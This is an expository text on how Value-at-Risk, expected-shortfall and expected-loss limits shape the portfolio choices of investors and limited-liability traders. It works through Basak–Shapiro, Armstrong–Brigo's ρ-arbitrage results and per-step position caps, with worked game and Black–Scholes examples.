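Basak and Shapiro propose replacing the limit on the probability of a loss with a limit on its expected size. Their condition is

E[ξ × (F − W)⁺] ≤ ε,

where (F − W)⁺ is the shortfall below the floor, or zero if there is none. The left-hand side is the price today of a contract that would make good every shortfall. Unlike expected shortfall, this measure counts everything below a fixed floor and weights it by market prices.

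A risk-averse investor again divides the states into three regions, but it partly insures the bad one. Its wealth there is I((y − z)ξ), where z measures how tightly the limit binds. Subtracting z makes the investor act as though money in those states were cheaper, so it buys more and ends up with at least as much as it would without the limit. Wealth no longer drops suddenly at the edge of the bad region, which removes the reason to bet heavily there. With constant relative risk aversion, the investor never holds a larger share of stocks than it would without the limit.

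In the game, the price of the shortfall is a quarter of the sum of the amounts by which the four payoffs fall short of 100. Under the VaR plan this price is 9.6, so an expected-loss limit of 9.6 allows losses with the same total price.

| Logarithmic agent | WW | WL | LW | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 | 96 | 96 | 64 |
| VaR limit, floor 100, level 20% | 138.5 | 100 | 100 | 61.5 |
| Expected-loss limit of 9.6 | 138.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 65.4 |
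| Expected-loss limit of 5 | 120 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Under the limit of 9.6, the agent accepts small losses after WL and LW and has more left after LL. It stakes 18% of its wealth at first, then 17% after a win or 20% after a loss. But it finishes below 100 with probability 0.64, the same as with no limit, while under VaR that probability is 0.16. Someone who cares only about reaching the floor would prefer the VaR limit.

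Basak and Shapiro report that, in many realistic cases, the VaR investor's losses in its bad region are two to ten times as large as under an expected-loss limit. Part of that gap comes from comparing VaR with much stricter limits. At a 5% level and a one-year horizon, the logarithmic investor's losses are 9.9 times as large if the expected-loss limit is 0.5% of starting wealth, but 2.6 times as large if it is 2%.

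A fairer comparison matches the total cost of losses. Over three months, the VaR losses cost 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.7% of starting wealth at VaR levels of 1%, 2.5% and 5%. They are 1.96, 1.57 and 1.31 times as large as the losses under expected-loss limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The expected-loss limit still does better, but by much less than a factor of ten.

### Adding sudden jumps in prices

In Basak and Shapiro's market, prices move continuously. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013), a conference draft, adds sudden falls in the stock price and lets the investor trade options, which keeps the market complete. Because other investors dislike sudden falls, protection against them costs more than their true frequency would justify. The draft measures this premium by the ratio of the frequency of falls implied by market prices to the true frequency.

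A higher premium makes the limited investor behave more like an investor who insures every state. Halfway through the year, it has more wealth in average and bad conditions and less in good ones, and it has more than the unlimited investor in more of the bad conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jump risk eases the problem Basak and Shapiro found.

The alleviation applies only to wealth before the horizon. At the horizon, where the limit is supposed to control losses, the problem remains and even grows. The investor still leaves its wealth unprotected in the worst 1% of states. In those states, its wealth is 1/y times that of an unlimited logarithmic investor, where y is the multiplier from the budget equation. The draft gives y as 1.12 without a jump premium, 1.22 when prices imply jumps 1.5 times as often as they happen, and 1.34 when prices imply them twice as often. The limited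 investor therefore finishes with 11%, 18% and 25% less, respectively.

Jumps also make the limit easier to break by mistake. With no premium, the bad region in the draft's example starts at a ratio of 2.23. When prices imply jumps 1.5 times as often as they happen, it should start at 3.51. An investor who ignored the premium and kept using 2.23 would leave too many states uninsured and fall below the floor with a probability above 1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such errors may have contributed to failures in the financial crisis, but they don't test this against data from any firm.

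### Agents that already risk everything

The result changes for an agent that would finish with nothing in bad states anyway. The risk-neutral agent in the game puts all its money on WW and finishes with 400/0/0/0. Suppose its chance of finishing with less than 50 must be at most 20%. It then falls short of 50 in LL, as the logarithmic agent did, secures the required 50 in each of WL and LW, and puts the rest on WW, for payoffs of 300/50/50/0.

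The agent first stakes 75. If it wins, it has 175 and stakes 125, so it finishes with 300 or 50. If it loses, it has 25 and stakes all of it, because only a win can bring it back to 50. Even with this all-or-nothing bet, the limit reduces the agent's overall chance of ruin from 64% to 16%. It also reduces mean wealth from 144 to 132, and the worst outcome is still zero.

Life insurers can face similar incentives. *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) studies contracts that promise policyholders a guaranteed sum and a share of any large surplus. The insurer invests for its shareholders, who receive what is left. If the fund falls short of the guarantee, the policyholders take all of it and the shareholders get nothing. The shareholders' utility, as a function of the size of the fund, is therefore flat up to the guarantee and rises beyond it, so it isn't concave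 overall, even though the shareholders are averse to risk in their own payoff.

Another version of the paper, *Optimal investment for participating insurance contracts under VaR-Regulation* (2018), shows how to solve this problem with a method called concavification. It replaces the flat part of the curve, and some of the rising part, with a straight line from zero wealth to the point where the line just touches the curve. The insurer never chooses a fund size between zero and that point, because it does better with an empty fund in some states and a large one in others. Without regulation, it leaves the fund empty in all the worst states, since any money there would go to the policyholders, while the same money in better states would benefit the shareholders.

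In a small version using the game, the insurer's fund starts at 100, policyholders are owed the first 100, and shareholders value the remainder by its square root. Without regulation, the insurer chooses 400/0/0/0. If the regulator requires the fund to finish with at least 100 with at least 80% probability, the outcomes become about 153/124/124/0. The policyholders' chance of getting nothing falls from 64% to 16%, and their average payment rises from 36 to 84.

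In the full model too, a binding VaR limit shrinks the region where the fund ends at zero but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives policyholders higher expected utility than no regulation. Requiring a minimum amount in every state protects them more fully in bad times but considerably lowers the fund in good ones. For some contracts, policyholders can be better off under a VaR limit than under a low guaranteed minimum.

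Dong and Zheng (2020), in *Optimal investment with S-shaped utility and trading and Value at Risk constraints*, analyse a pension-fund manager with S-shaped utility and trading restrictions. There too, a terminal VaR limit can reduce losses in bad economic conditions.

### The role of the floor on wealth

The results for insurers and for Basak and Shapiro's investor are compatible. A VaR limit forces the agent to hold more wealth in the middling states, and it can fund some of this by holding less in the worst ones. Basak and Shapiro's investor can do this because its utility function makes it keep some wealth in every state. The insurer and the risk-neutral agent already have none in the worst states, and wealth can't fall below zero, so they have to give up wealth in the good states instead.

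If shareholders instead had logarithmic utility over their own payoff, receiving nothing would be infinitely bad for them, so the insurer would always keep the fund above the guarantee. A VaR limit set at the guarantee would then have no effect.

*Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* considers a second contract, in which policyholders always receive the guarantee and shareholders count any shortfall as their own loss. The shareholders' utility is S-shaped, and the unregulated insurer again empties the fund in the worst states. The floor at zero matters here too, because it limits the shareholders' loss to the guarantee. VaR regulation also makes the insurer more prudent under this contract.

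If the risk-neutral agent in the game could finish as much as 1,000 in debt, it would choose 3,400/−1,000/−1,000/−1,000 without a limit and 1,300/50/50/−1,000 with the VaR floor at 50. The limit still makes finishing in debt less likely, but the size of the debt depends entirely on how much the lender allows. If nobody capped the debt, the agent would have no best plan. Each extra unit owed after LL lowers its mean wealth by 0.16 and funds an extra unit after WW, which raises the mean by 0.36. The agent could keep making this exchange without breaching the VaR limit, because the payoff after LL does not affect the probability of reaching 50.

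## Expected shortfall checked at the end, and the agent that does not bear its losses

Unlike VaR, ES accounts for the size of the losses in the tail as well as their probability. In the game of two bets, an ES limit therefore protects every outcome. In longer games, and in standard models of financial markets, an agent with unlimited credit can evade the limit entirely by making a loss larger and rarer at the same time.

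### Two rounds, where the limit works

Suppose the worst 20% of outcomes must average at least 25. For an agent that starts with 100, this means an expected shortfall of at most 75. Without the limit, the risk-neutral agent finishes with 400 after WW and zero after WL, LW or LL. With the limit, it puts 25 aside and stakes the other 75 as before, so it finishes with 325 after WW and 25 otherwise. Its mean wealth falls from 144 to 133, and its worst outcome rises from zero to 25. Under a VaR limit with a floor of 25 at the same 20% level, it would finish with 350 after WW, 25 after WL or LW, and zero after LL.

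The two limits differ in how they treat LL. LL has probability 0.16, so it makes up most of the worst 20%, and the other 0.04 comes from WL or LW. If the agent took one unit away from LL, it would have to add four units to both WL and LW to keep the average of the worst 20% at 25, and it would rather spend that money on WW.

Under the ES limit, a risk-neutral agent with unlimited credit still chooses 325/25/25/25, even if it never has to repay what it owes. The same agent had no best plan under a VaR limit.

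An ES limit also avoids the harm that the VaR limit did to the cautious agent. Without a limit, the logarithmic agent's worst 20% of outcomes average 70.4. If the limit requires them to average 80, the agent chooses wealth of about 136.5/93.4/93.4/76.6. Its wealth after LL rises from 64 to 76.6, whereas the VaR limit lowered it to 61.5.

### Longer games and doubled stakes

With more rounds and unlimited credit, the agent can use the doubling plan described earlier, with a first stake of 1. Over n rounds it finishes 1 ahead unless it loses every round, which happens with probability 0.4ⁿ and leaves it 2ⁿ − 1 behind. Write p for the level, to keep it apart from other symbols below. If 0.4ⁿ is smaller than p, the worst share p of outcomes contains the all-losses result and, for the rest, gains of 1. Hence

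ES = [0.4ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1) − (p − 0.4ⁿ)] / p = 0.8ⁿ/p − 1.

Each extra round roughly doubles the possible loss but multiplies its probability by 0.4. Expected shortfall depends on the product of the loss and its probability, which therefore shrinks by about a fifth with each round.

The agent can scale up the plan by choosing a larger first stake. If it starts with 100 and its worst 20% must average at least 25, the first stake can be as large as 75/(0.8ⁿ/0.2 − 1):

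| Rounds | Largest first stake | Usual final wealth | Probability of losing every round | Debt in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 134 | 16% | 2 |
| 4 | 72 | 172 | 2.6% | 973 |
| 6 | 241 | 341 | 0.41% | 15,107 |
| 7 | 1,544 | 1,644 | 0.16% | about 196,000 |
| 8 | no maximum | no maximum | 0.07% | no maximum |

At eight rounds, the basic plan has an ES of −0.16, which means that even the worst 20% of outcomes average a gain. If the agent multiplies every stake by a million, the ES falls to about −161,000, so the larger bet looks safer. At a level of 1%, the ES is negative from 21 rounds onward, and larger bets again look safer. At 21 rounds, the agent has about a 4 in a billion chance of losing about 2.1 million for each unit it stands to gain.

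The limit becomes weak before it fails completely. At seven rounds it still sets a maximum, but it allows a debt of almost 2,000 times the agent's starting wealth. Even a risk-neutral agent that counts every loss in full prefers doubling to the long shot from six rounds onwards, because the mean gain from doubling is 1 − 0.8ⁿ per unit of first stake.

### The irrelevance theorem

Armstrong and Brigo proved a general version of this result for agents that are risk-seeking in the left tail, such as those with limited liability. In their setting, the agent can bring its expected utility as close as it likes to the highest value of its utility function, with or without an ES limit on the final outcome.

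The theorem assumes that the agent can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price and take on any amount of debt. It also assumes that the price-to-probability ratio has no upper bound, and that the market is divisible finely enough for the agent to pick out an event of any small probability.

In the proof, the agent's payoff is k₁ almost always and k₂, a large negative amount, with a small probability a. The agent places the loss in the states with the highest price-to-probability ratios, and q is the average ratio in those states.

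**Meeting the limit.** Suppose the worst share p of outcomes must average at least m. If a is below p, that share contains the loss and some of the gains, so its average is [a·k₂ + (p − a)k₁]/p. Setting this equal to m gives

k₂ = k₁ − p(k₁ − m)/a.

The payoff then meets the limit exactly, however small a is. Halving the probability of the loss roughly doubles its permitted size.

**Paying for it.** With an interest rate of zero, a certain payment of k₁ costs k₁. The agent gives up p(k₁ − m)/a in the loss states, where one unit costs a·q. The probability a cancels, and the total price is

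k₁ − pq(k₁ − m) = k₁(1 − pq) + pqm.

If q is below 1/p, a higher gain costs more, so the agent's budget limits the gain. If q is above 1/p, the price falls as the gain rises, because the buyers of protection against the loss pay the agent more than the extra gain costs. The agent can then afford any gain by choosing k₁ large enough.

**Ignoring the loss.** The agent's expected utility is (1 − a)u(k₁) + a·u(k₂). For an agent that is risk-seeking in the left tail, u(k₂) is greater than −c|k₂|^η, with η below 1. The loss is smaller than p(k₁ − m)/a, so

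a·u(k₂) > −c · a^(1−η) · [p(k₁ − m)]^η.

The right-hand side goes to zero as a does. Expected utility therefore approaches u(k₁), and the agent can raise k₁ without limit. Since no plan can give more than the highest value of u, the ES limit does not reduce the expected utility the agent can achieve.

The limit fails because it controls only the product of the loss and its probability. The price of the loss also depends on q, and its effect on the agent's utility also depends on the curvature of u. By making the loss rarer and larger, the agent can raise its price and reduce its effect on utility while ES stays the same. The theorem also covers VaR, since VaR is never greater than ES at the same level.

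Even if the agent has linear utility, so that the loss still counts in its calculation, its expected utility still approaches (1 − p)k₁ + pm, which grows with k₁. If the agent's disutility instead rises with the square of its loss, making the loss rarer for a given k₁ lowers its expected utility without bound. This is why Armstrong and Brigo propose limits based on a concave utility function instead of ES.

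In the game, the doubling plan produces the same two-valued payoff. One unit paid after n losses costs 0.5ⁿ and has probability 0.4ⁿ, so the worst-state ratio is 1.25ⁿ. This ratio first exceeds 1/p at eight rounds when p is 20% (5.96 against 5) and at 21 rounds when p is 1% (108 against 100). In a game of fixed length, the agent can't reduce the probability of the loss below 0.4ⁿ, but it can still raise the stakes.

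### A Black–Scholes market

The Black–Scholes model, the standard starting point for pricing options, has one risk-free asset and one stock whose price moves continuously and with constant volatility. The Sharpe ratio θ is the stock's expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility. Over T years, the price-to-probability ratio is

exp(−θ²T/2 − θ√T·z),

where z is a standard normal variable and low values of z mean a low stock price. If θ is positive, the ratio grows without bound as z falls. The theorem therefore applies at every level, however strict. Armstrong and Brigo (2018), in *Rogue traders versus value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, presented this case to practitioners.

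An example gives an idea of the losses involved. Let θ be 0.6, the horizon one year, the interest rate zero and the agent's capital 1. The limit applies to the final payoff, and the worst 1% of outcomes may average a debt of at most 1. If the agent wants to finish with 1.5 almost always, the price formula becomes

1.5 − 0.01q × 2.5 = 1,

so q must be 20. The agent reaches this ratio by placing its loss in roughly the worst 1.7 outcomes in ten million. Those states have a total price of 3.4 in a million, 20 times their probability. The loss that makes the ES limit hold exactly is then about 147,000.

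| Usual final wealth | Ratio needed | Probability of the loss | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.53% | 2.85 |
| 1.25 | 11 | 1 in 44,000 | 982 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 1.7 in ten million | 147,000 |
| 10 | 82 | 3 in 100 trillion | 3.6 trillion |

These debts barely lower the expected utility of an agent with Tversky and Kahneman's utility function and a benchmark of 1. In the third row, the gain adds 0.54 and the loss of 147,000 subtracts 0.013. In the last row, the gain adds 6.9 and the loss subtracts less than 0.01.

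The table also shows how fast the required debts grow. Some traders could arrange the debt needed for an improvement from 1 to 1.1. Nobody could lend 3.6 trillion times the agent's capital or estimate a probability of 3 in 100 trillion from experience. The mathematical limit, in which the agent can attain any utility, is well beyond these values.

### ρ-arbitrage

In a follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) asked which feature of ES causes the problem and how much the problem depends on the market. They defined a ρ-arbitrage, for any risk measure ρ, as a payoff that has some chance of a gain and whose price and measured risk are both zero or negative. Ordinary arbitrage, a free chance of profit with no possible loss, is the special case in which ρ counts any possible loss as a positive risk. In the game, the eight-round doubling plan is a ρ-arbitrage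 for ES at 20%. It costs nothing to enter and has an ES of −0.16.

An agent can add any multiple of such a payoff to its existing position without raising either the price or the measured risk. This follows from two properties of ES. The risk of two combined positions is never greater than the sum of their separate risks, and doubling a position doubles its risk. Armstrong and Brigo consider the second property, called positive homogeneity, the main fault, because doubling a position with zero risk leaves the risk at zero.

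They call a limit ineffective if a risk-neutral agent with limited liability can reach any expected utility under it, whatever its budget. Even an agent deep in debt could clear the debt and still expect an unlimited gain. A limit on a coherent risk measure, such as ES, is ineffective exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage. Lowering the permitted ES doesn't help, since an agent can scale up the arbitrage under a limit of 1 as well as under a limit of 1,000.

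For a complete and finely divisible market, the follow-up also proves that an ES-arbitrage exists if and only if the ratio reaches 1/p with positive probability. The price formula leads to the same condition, because with m = 0 the two-valued payoff has an ES of zero and costs k₁(1 − pq), which is negative once q exceeds 1/p. The harder half of the proof shows that the two-valued payoff is the cheapest among payoffs with zero ES, the same lower bound on the outcome and the same minimum gain outside the worst share p.

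Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, reach a matching result by starting from an investor who wants a high mean return and low risk. They call it ρ-arbitrage when no portfolio is efficient, so the investor can always improve one of the two without giving up the other. For ES, ρ-arbitrage is ruled out exactly when some set of prices consistent with the market keeps the price-to-probability ratio below 1/p by a fixed margin. A complete market has only one consistent set of prices, so the condition reduces to Armstrong and Brigo's. An incomplete market, where the agent can't buy every payoff, may have many, and only one of them has to meet the condition.

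Their work also shows that replacing ES with another positively homogeneous risk measure would not remove the problem in every market if the new measure is less strict than the worst possible loss. For any such measure, they can construct a market that has no ordinary arbitrage but does have a ρ-arbitrage. The construction needs only one asset with a positive mean, some chance of a loss and a negative measured risk. It does not establish whether such assets exist in actual markets.

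### How much credit the agent needs

The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent has unlimited credit. In the original version of the game, wealth could not fall below zero. Suppose the agent plays eight rounds under that rule, and the worst 20% of outcomes must average 25. The ratio in the all-losses state is still above the threshold, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave that state at zero and secure 25.08 in every other state. This costs 24.98, compared with 25 for securing 25 in every state. The agent leaves the worst state unprotected, as it would under a VaR limit, but saves only 0.02 and gains no unlimited payoff.

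A finite credit limit has a similar effect in the Black–Scholes example. An agent that can owe at most 982 cannot secure more than 1.25 in 99% of outcomes, because the two-valued payoff is the cheapest of its kind. It needs 150 times as much credit to secure 1.5.

Armstrong and Brigo's argument is more convincing for a trader inside a large bank, who can use more credit than their own wealth would support. Brigo told Risk.net in *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* that beyond some point such a trader has nothing else to lose. But the bank's capital is finite, and a counterparty would not value a claim at its full contractual price if the bank could never pay it.

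The agent earns its gain by selling protection, so it must also find buyers willing to pay several times the protection's expected value. Some will, because they need the money most in a crisis. But a buyer who suspects that the seller will be bankrupt in that crisis should pay less or demand collateral. Neither the theorem nor its proof includes default or collateral. The follow-up acknowledges that fixed prices for unlimited quantities are an idealisation, which leaves out how large orders affect the price.

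### Whether the market is complete enough

Even with unlimited credit, an agent may be unable to take a position that loses money only in the rarest states. If it can only buy and hold assets whose returns are normally distributed, every portfolio's ES is its standard deviation times a constant, minus its mean. An ES-arbitrage then requires a Sharpe ratio at least as large as the constant. At the 1% level the constant is 2.665, a Sharpe ratio that Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistically high for an investment of a year or less. Herdegen and Khan calculate that a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 would make ES limits ineffective at levels above about 1.6%, including the Basel level of 2.5%. With options or continuous trading, a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 was enough at every level.

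Armstrong and Brigo accept that complete markets are an idealisation. They expect that in practice the agent's strategies would be very bad for a cautious risk manager, not infinitely bad as in the model. But they argue that anyone who relies on ES alone should explain which feature of real markets makes the limit work and demonstrate that it does.

The follow-up also tested the claim on actual bid and ask prices from five days in February 2014, for exchange-traded options on the S&P 500 share index that expired that March. For each day, it searched for the lowest level at which some buy-and-hold combination of options was an ES-arbitrage. That level depends on the assumed probabilities of index movements, so the test used two models.

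A GARCH model, which allows for calm and turbulent periods, was fitted to past returns. Under this model, the lowest level at which an arbitrage existed ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39% over the five days. A mixture of two normal distributions was fitted to the option prices, and under that model the lowest level was below 0.01% on all five days. An arbitrage at one level is also an arbitrage at any higher level, so a 1% or 2.5% limit would have failed on every day under both models, even with bid–ask spreads.

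These figures are uncertain. Two runs of the same GARCH simulation, each with a million simulated returns, gave 0.29% and less than 0.01% for 11 February. A level of 0.01% rests on only 100 of those returns. The mixture model used the same distribution for real probabilities and for market prices, which the follow-up describes as unrealistic. Any arbitrage under that model may partly reflect small errors in its fit to the prices. The test also fixed a maximum quantity for each option, then assumed that a trader could scale up the result. It shows that the necessary prices can exist, but not how much a trader could have made from them.

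Armstrong (2019), in the conference slides *Expected shortfall is ineffective against tail-risk seekers*, draws a more limited conclusion for incomplete markets. ES still works there below some level, though in realistic examples that level may be 0.01% or lower. A supervisor could in theory choose a level that strict, but would then have to estimate the average of the worst 0.01% of outcomes, and a sample can easily miss the losses that matter.

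There is little evidence so far that learned agents find such strategies by accident. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) looked for them in agents trained to hedge an options position, with ES at a level of 5% as one of the training objectives. It measured the risk of the difference between the learned positions and a benchmark hedge. A negative figure would have suggested that the agent was exploiting a gap in the risk measure, but every figure was positive. But these agents were trained to reduce risk, so they had less incentive to exploit the gap than an agent with limited liability.

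### The limit is checked only once

Practitioners might also object that firms recompute ES at least daily. Armstrong and Brigo point out that a shorter evaluation window would not by itself constrain the agent. If the limit covers the next ten days and the agent cares about its wealth in a year, it can buy a payoff that matures after ten days and keep the proceeds in bonds for the rest of the year.

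Repeating the check is a bigger change. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, emphasise that the earlier results hold only for a limit applied once to the final outcome. For example, the eight-round doubling plan starts with an ES of −0.16 at the 20% level. One loss raises the chance of losing every round from 0.07% to 0.16%, and the ES to 1.10. After seven losses, the ES is 255, because the agent is about to stake 128 on a bet that it loses with probability 0.4.

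## The same limits checked at every step

A limit checked at every step stops the doubling plan before its stakes grow large. Suppose the agent may stake at most 50 in any round. In an eight-round plan the last stake is 128 times the first, so the first can be at most 0.39, which is also the most the agent can win. A six-round plan allows a first stake of up to 1.56. The terminal ES limit, by contrast, allowed larger stakes in longer plans and, from eight rounds onwards, stakes of any size.

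Armstrong and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that trades a stock in continuous time and gives little weight to extreme losses. A terminal VaR or ES limit leaves this agent's best attainable utility unchanged. Applying the same measure at every moment caps the amount of stock it may hold, which is enough to constrain the agent, unless the stock has an implausibly high return for its risk.

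### From a projected loss to a cap on the position

A risk manager who checks the limit at every step doesn't know what the agent will do next, so the manager projects the loss over the evaluation window by assuming that the position stays unchanged until the window ends. The manager then compares the VaR or ES of that loss with a limit R.

In the simplest case the agent can hold one stock, and cash that earns no interest. The stock has an expected return of μ a year and a volatility of σ, and the agent holds an amount Π of it. If that amount stays fixed for a window of h years, the gain follows a normal distribution with mean μhΠ and standard deviation σ√h·Π. Hence

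VaR = zσ√h·Π − μh·Π,

where z is the number of standard deviations that marks off the tail, 2.326 at the 1% level. For ES, the average distance into the tail replaces z, and at the 1% level it is 2.665. Both measures grow in proportion to the position, so keeping them at or below R means

Π ≤ R / (zσ√h − μh).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their results with μ = 0.15, σ = 0.25, a level of 1%, a window of 30 trading days in a year of 250, and R = 1. For an agent with starting capital of 1, the VaR limit caps the holding at 5.45 times that capital and the ES limit at 4.70 times. An agent that bets against the stock faces tighter caps, 4.56 and 4.02, because it loses money when the stock rises and the stock is expected to rise.

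Freezing the position can also mean fixing the number of shares or the fraction of wealth held in stock. With the same figures and a VaR limit of half the agent's wealth, the cap is 2.7 times wealth if the amount held in stock is fixed, 2.9 times if the number of shares is fixed, and 3.5 times if the fraction of wealth is fixed. Fixing the fraction gives the highest cap because it assumes that the agent sells stock as it loses money. With a limit of 10% of wealth, all three methods give a cap between 0.55 and 0.59 times wealth.

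The cap also changes with market conditions. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) uses a simpler version of the formula, in which the largest allowed position is R divided by the product of a constant and volatility. If volatility doubles in a crisis and losses reduce R by a fifth, a firm at its limit must cut its position to 40% of its original size. A per-step limit can therefore force a firm to sell at the worst time, even if it would rather hold on.

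### Investors who are cautious anyway

For risk-averse investors, re-evaluating the limit removes much of the problem that Basak and Shapiro found with VaR at the horizon. Yiu (2004), in *Optimal portfolios under a value-at-risk constraint*, imposed a VaR limit continuously on an investor with several risky assets and found that the investor put less into them. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, found that a trader under a re-evaluated VaR limit always takes less risk than without one, and that extreme losses become less likely.

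Cuoco and colleagues attribute the earlier, more pessimistic results to static or dynamically inconsistent models. Under a terminal limit, the plan that looks best at the start may not look best halfway through, so the analysis has to assume that the investor sticks to it. A per-step limit applies only to the position held now.

In the game of two bets, for example, the logarithmic agent would stake a fifth of its wealth each round without a limit. Since the VaR and ES of a single round equal the stake, a per-step limit of 10% of current wealth caps the stake at a tenth.

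| Logarithmic agent | WW | WL | LW | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 144 | 96 | 96 | 64 |
| Terminal VaR, floor 100, level 20% | 138.5 | 100 | 100 | 61.5 |
| Per-step limit of 10% of wealth | 121 | 99 | 99 | 81 |

The per-step limit forbids the 24% stake the agent placed after a first loss under the terminal limit, and every result moves closer to 100.

Cuoco and colleagues also show that an investor under a per-step limit on tail conditional expectation, which is the same as ES when losses follow a continuous distribution, behaves as it would under a suitably chosen VaR limit, and vice versa. With the frozen position and normal returns described above, each measure equals a multiple of the standard deviation, minus the mean, so ES at a level of 1% imposes the same cap as VaR at about 0.38%. The two measures led to very different payoffs at the horizon because the agent could shape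 the tail, but it cannot change the tail's shape over a short window with a frozen holding of stock.

These reassuring findings depend on expected returns and volatility staying constant. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006) let both vary in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, and found that VaR limits can lead banks to take more risk when volatility is high. The banks anticipate that the limit may bind later and adjust their current holdings.

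*Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset* (Barucci and Cosso, 2011) studies a stock that becomes more volatile as its price falls and can become worthless. Without a limit, an investor slightly more cautious than one with logarithmic utility holds slightly less of the stock than they otherwise would, because it does well just when investment conditions are improving anyway. The VaR cap is tightest relative to what the investor wants when volatility is low, so it removes part of the benefit of those good conditions. The investor then has less reason to hold back and, while the cap is not yet binding, owns more of the stock than they would without it.

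The effect is small. Barucci and Cosso could calculate it only for investors whose utility is very close to logarithmic, for whom it is nearly zero by construction. It also reverses when default is very likely, and an investor less cautious than the logarithmic one takes less risk under the limit. Still, the effect shows that re-evaluated VaR doesn't always make cautious investors safer.

### Why a cap blocks the two-valued payoff

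An agent that can trade only the stock, not options on it, must produce the terminal theorem's two-valued payoff by adjusting its holding as the price moves. This requires very large trades near the horizon.

The mildest plan in the Black–Scholes example leaves the agent with 1.1 almost always and a debt of 2.85 with probability 0.53%. With a volatility of 0.25, the agent starts by holding stock worth about 0.93 of its capital. But if one trading day remains and the price is at the boundary between the two results, a small move decides between 1.1 and −2.85, and the agent needs a holding of about 100 times its capital to track it. The required holding grows without bound as the horizon approaches, so the agent cannot reliably carry out the plan under a cap of 5.45.

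The more extreme plans fail sooner. The plan that ends with either 1.5 or a debt of 147,000 requires stock worth 9.4 times the agent's capital on the first day, which is already over the cap. In the bad case, one day before the end, it requires stock worth about 3.7 million times the agent's capital. Armstrong and colleagues note that trading desks know this problem from digital options, which pay either a fixed sum or nothing. Banks often tell a desk to close a large position in these options when expiry is near and the price is close to the boundary between the two payoffs.

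Their general proof replaces the agent's utility with something simpler and more generous. The utility function u is S-shaped around zero, with u(0) = 0, and its slope vanishes for extreme losses. For any constant C > 0, however small, there is then a slope m such that

u(x) ≤ C + m·max(x, 0).

An agent that maximised the right-hand side would always hold the largest permitted position, because that function has no penalty for losses. Its final wealth would be normally distributed around its starting wealth plus the expected gain. If it starts deep in debt, a capped position gives it almost no chance of ending above zero, so the right-hand side averages little more than C. The real agent can do no better. Without a limit, the real agent could get arbitrarily close to the highest value of u from any starting wealth, even deep in debt.

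### When the cap exists

The formula for the cap works only if its denominator is positive, which means that zσ√h must exceed μh. Dividing both by σh turns this into a condition on the Sharpe ratio:

μ/σ < z/√h.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a per-step VaR limit is effective if and only if the stock's Sharpe ratio, ignoring its sign, is below this threshold. For ES, 2.665 again takes the place of z at the 1% level. With an interest rate of r, the factor 1/√h becomes

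√((e^(2rh) − 1)/(2r)) × r/(e^(rh) − 1),

which makes almost no difference over short windows.

The condition does not depend on the limit R. If the stock's expected return over the window outweighs the tail term, the projected VaR is negative for a holding of any size, and a larger holding makes it more negative. Lowering R from 1,000 to 1 therefore does not restrict such an agent any further. This is the same weakness as ρ-arbitrage, and both arise because doubling a position doubles its measured risk.

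The other half of the proof shows that an agent above the threshold can exploit this freedom. For a stock with a positive excess return, the price-to-probability ratio is highest in the states where the stock price is low, so the agent places its huge loss there. The resulting payoff rises with the stock price, so the agent can produce it by buying varying amounts of the stock, which the limit no longer restricts, without ever betting against it.

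The table gives the thresholds at a level of 1%, and the caps for R = 1 with the same stock as before.

| Evaluation window | VaR threshold | ES threshold | VaR cap | ES cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 36.8 | 42.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| 10 trading days | 11.6 | 13.3 | 9.06 | 7.86 |
| 30 trading days | 6.72 | 7.69 | 5.45 | 4.70 |
| 1 year | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.32 | 1.94 |

The stock in the example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, compared with about 0.42 for US shares between 1950 and 2015. At the Basel level of 2.5% and base window of ten days, the threshold for ES is a Sharpe ratio of about 11.7, far above that of ordinary shares.

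Armstrong and colleagues advise a short window and a strict level to keep the threshold high. But the table shows that with R unchanged, a shorter window also loosens the cap, because the stock has less time to fall. A manager who shortens the window therefore has to lower R as well. For a realistic stock, the danger of a long window is remote, because at a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 the VaR limit would stop working only with a window of about 15 years.

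With several assets, the ratio that matters belongs to the best combination of them. For two assets with Sharpe ratios θ₁ and θ₂ and correlation ρ, Armstrong and colleagues show that the limit is effective if

√((θ₁² + θ₂² − 2ρθ₁θ₂)/(1 − ρ²)) is below the threshold.

Two uncorrelated stocks with ratios of 0.6 have a combined ratio of 0.85, which is harmless. If their correlation were −0.99, the combined ratio would be 8.5, above both thresholds for the 30-day window. Each stock would then almost cancel the other's losses while both kept their expected gains, and any amount of the pair would pass the check. The same would happen if the risk model wrongly estimated such a correlation.

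Below the threshold, the VaR or ES limit is equivalent to a fixed cap on the position, so a firm could impose the cap directly. The cap is easier to run continuously, since a trading system doesn't need to project losses to reject an order that would exceed it.

### All or nothing

A cap limits the size of the agent's position but does not make the agent cautious. Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour most fully for a stock with no excess return and an interest rate of zero. Holding this stock is a fair gamble, so a risk-averse investor would hold none. With the other figures unchanged, the largest position in this case is R/(zσ√h), which is 4.96 for VaR and 4.33 for ES.

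The agent's best strategy is to hold the maximum position while its wealth is below a certain boundary. Once its wealth reaches the boundary, it sells everything and stays in cash until the horizon. The boundary is always above zero, the point where losses begin, and it falls towards zero as the horizon approaches.

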